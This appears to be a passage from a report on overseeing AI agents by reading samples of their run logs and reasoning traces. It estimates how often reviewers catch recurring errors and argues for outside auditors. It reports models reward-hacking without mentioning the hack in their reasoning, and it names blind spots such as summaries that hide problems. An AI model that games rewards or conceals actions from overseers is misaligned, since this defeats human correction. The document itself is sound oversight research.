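The main drawback is the time required. Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 runs a week, and each run's summary takes three minutes to read and its full log takes 30. Reading all the summaries would take 50 hours a week.

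| Share of runs read in full | Extra hours per week | Chance of catching a single error | Chance of catching an error that recurs in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 2% | 30% |
| 5% | 25 | 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 50 | 9% | 85% |
| 20% | 100 | 18% | 98% |

Reading a tenth of the logs would double the company's reading time. Reading 20% instead of 10% would take another 50 hours and raise the chance of catching the recurring error by only 13 percentage points. The company could use some of that time to read more of the riskiest runs, as long as it kept choosing others at random. If it chose only runs with suspicious summaries, it would miss the ones whose summaries hid the problem.

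Assuming that overseers notice 90% of errors is optimistic, since people who checked the web agent's answers caught only about half of the wrong ones. If overseers noticed 30% of the errors in full logs, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of catching the recurring error would fall from 85% to 46%.

The readings may not be independent either. Suppose a reader always recognises nine kinds of error in ten and never recognises the tenth. The reader's average recognition rate is still 90%, but the chance of catching an error that recurs in 20 runs falls to 0.90 × (1 − 0.90^20), or about 79%. More readings by the same person could never raise that chance above 90%, so it helps to share the work among people with different expertise.

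Outside auditors usually can't take such a sample, because the leading providers don't share raw traces. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified third parties access to these traces. They acknowledge that providers have commercial concerns and that traces sometimes contain dangerous information. Those are reasons to choose auditors carefully, but not to exclude them all.

The usefulness of even a full trace depends on how the model was trained. Suppose overseers could recognise a hack only when the model mentioned it in its reasoning. If they read 10% of traces, they would have an 81% chance of catching a hack that recurred 20 times, given the share of silent (unmentioned) hacks at the start of Google's run, and a 69% chance given the share at the end. To find the silent hacks, overseers would have to compare the reasoning with the log of what the model did.
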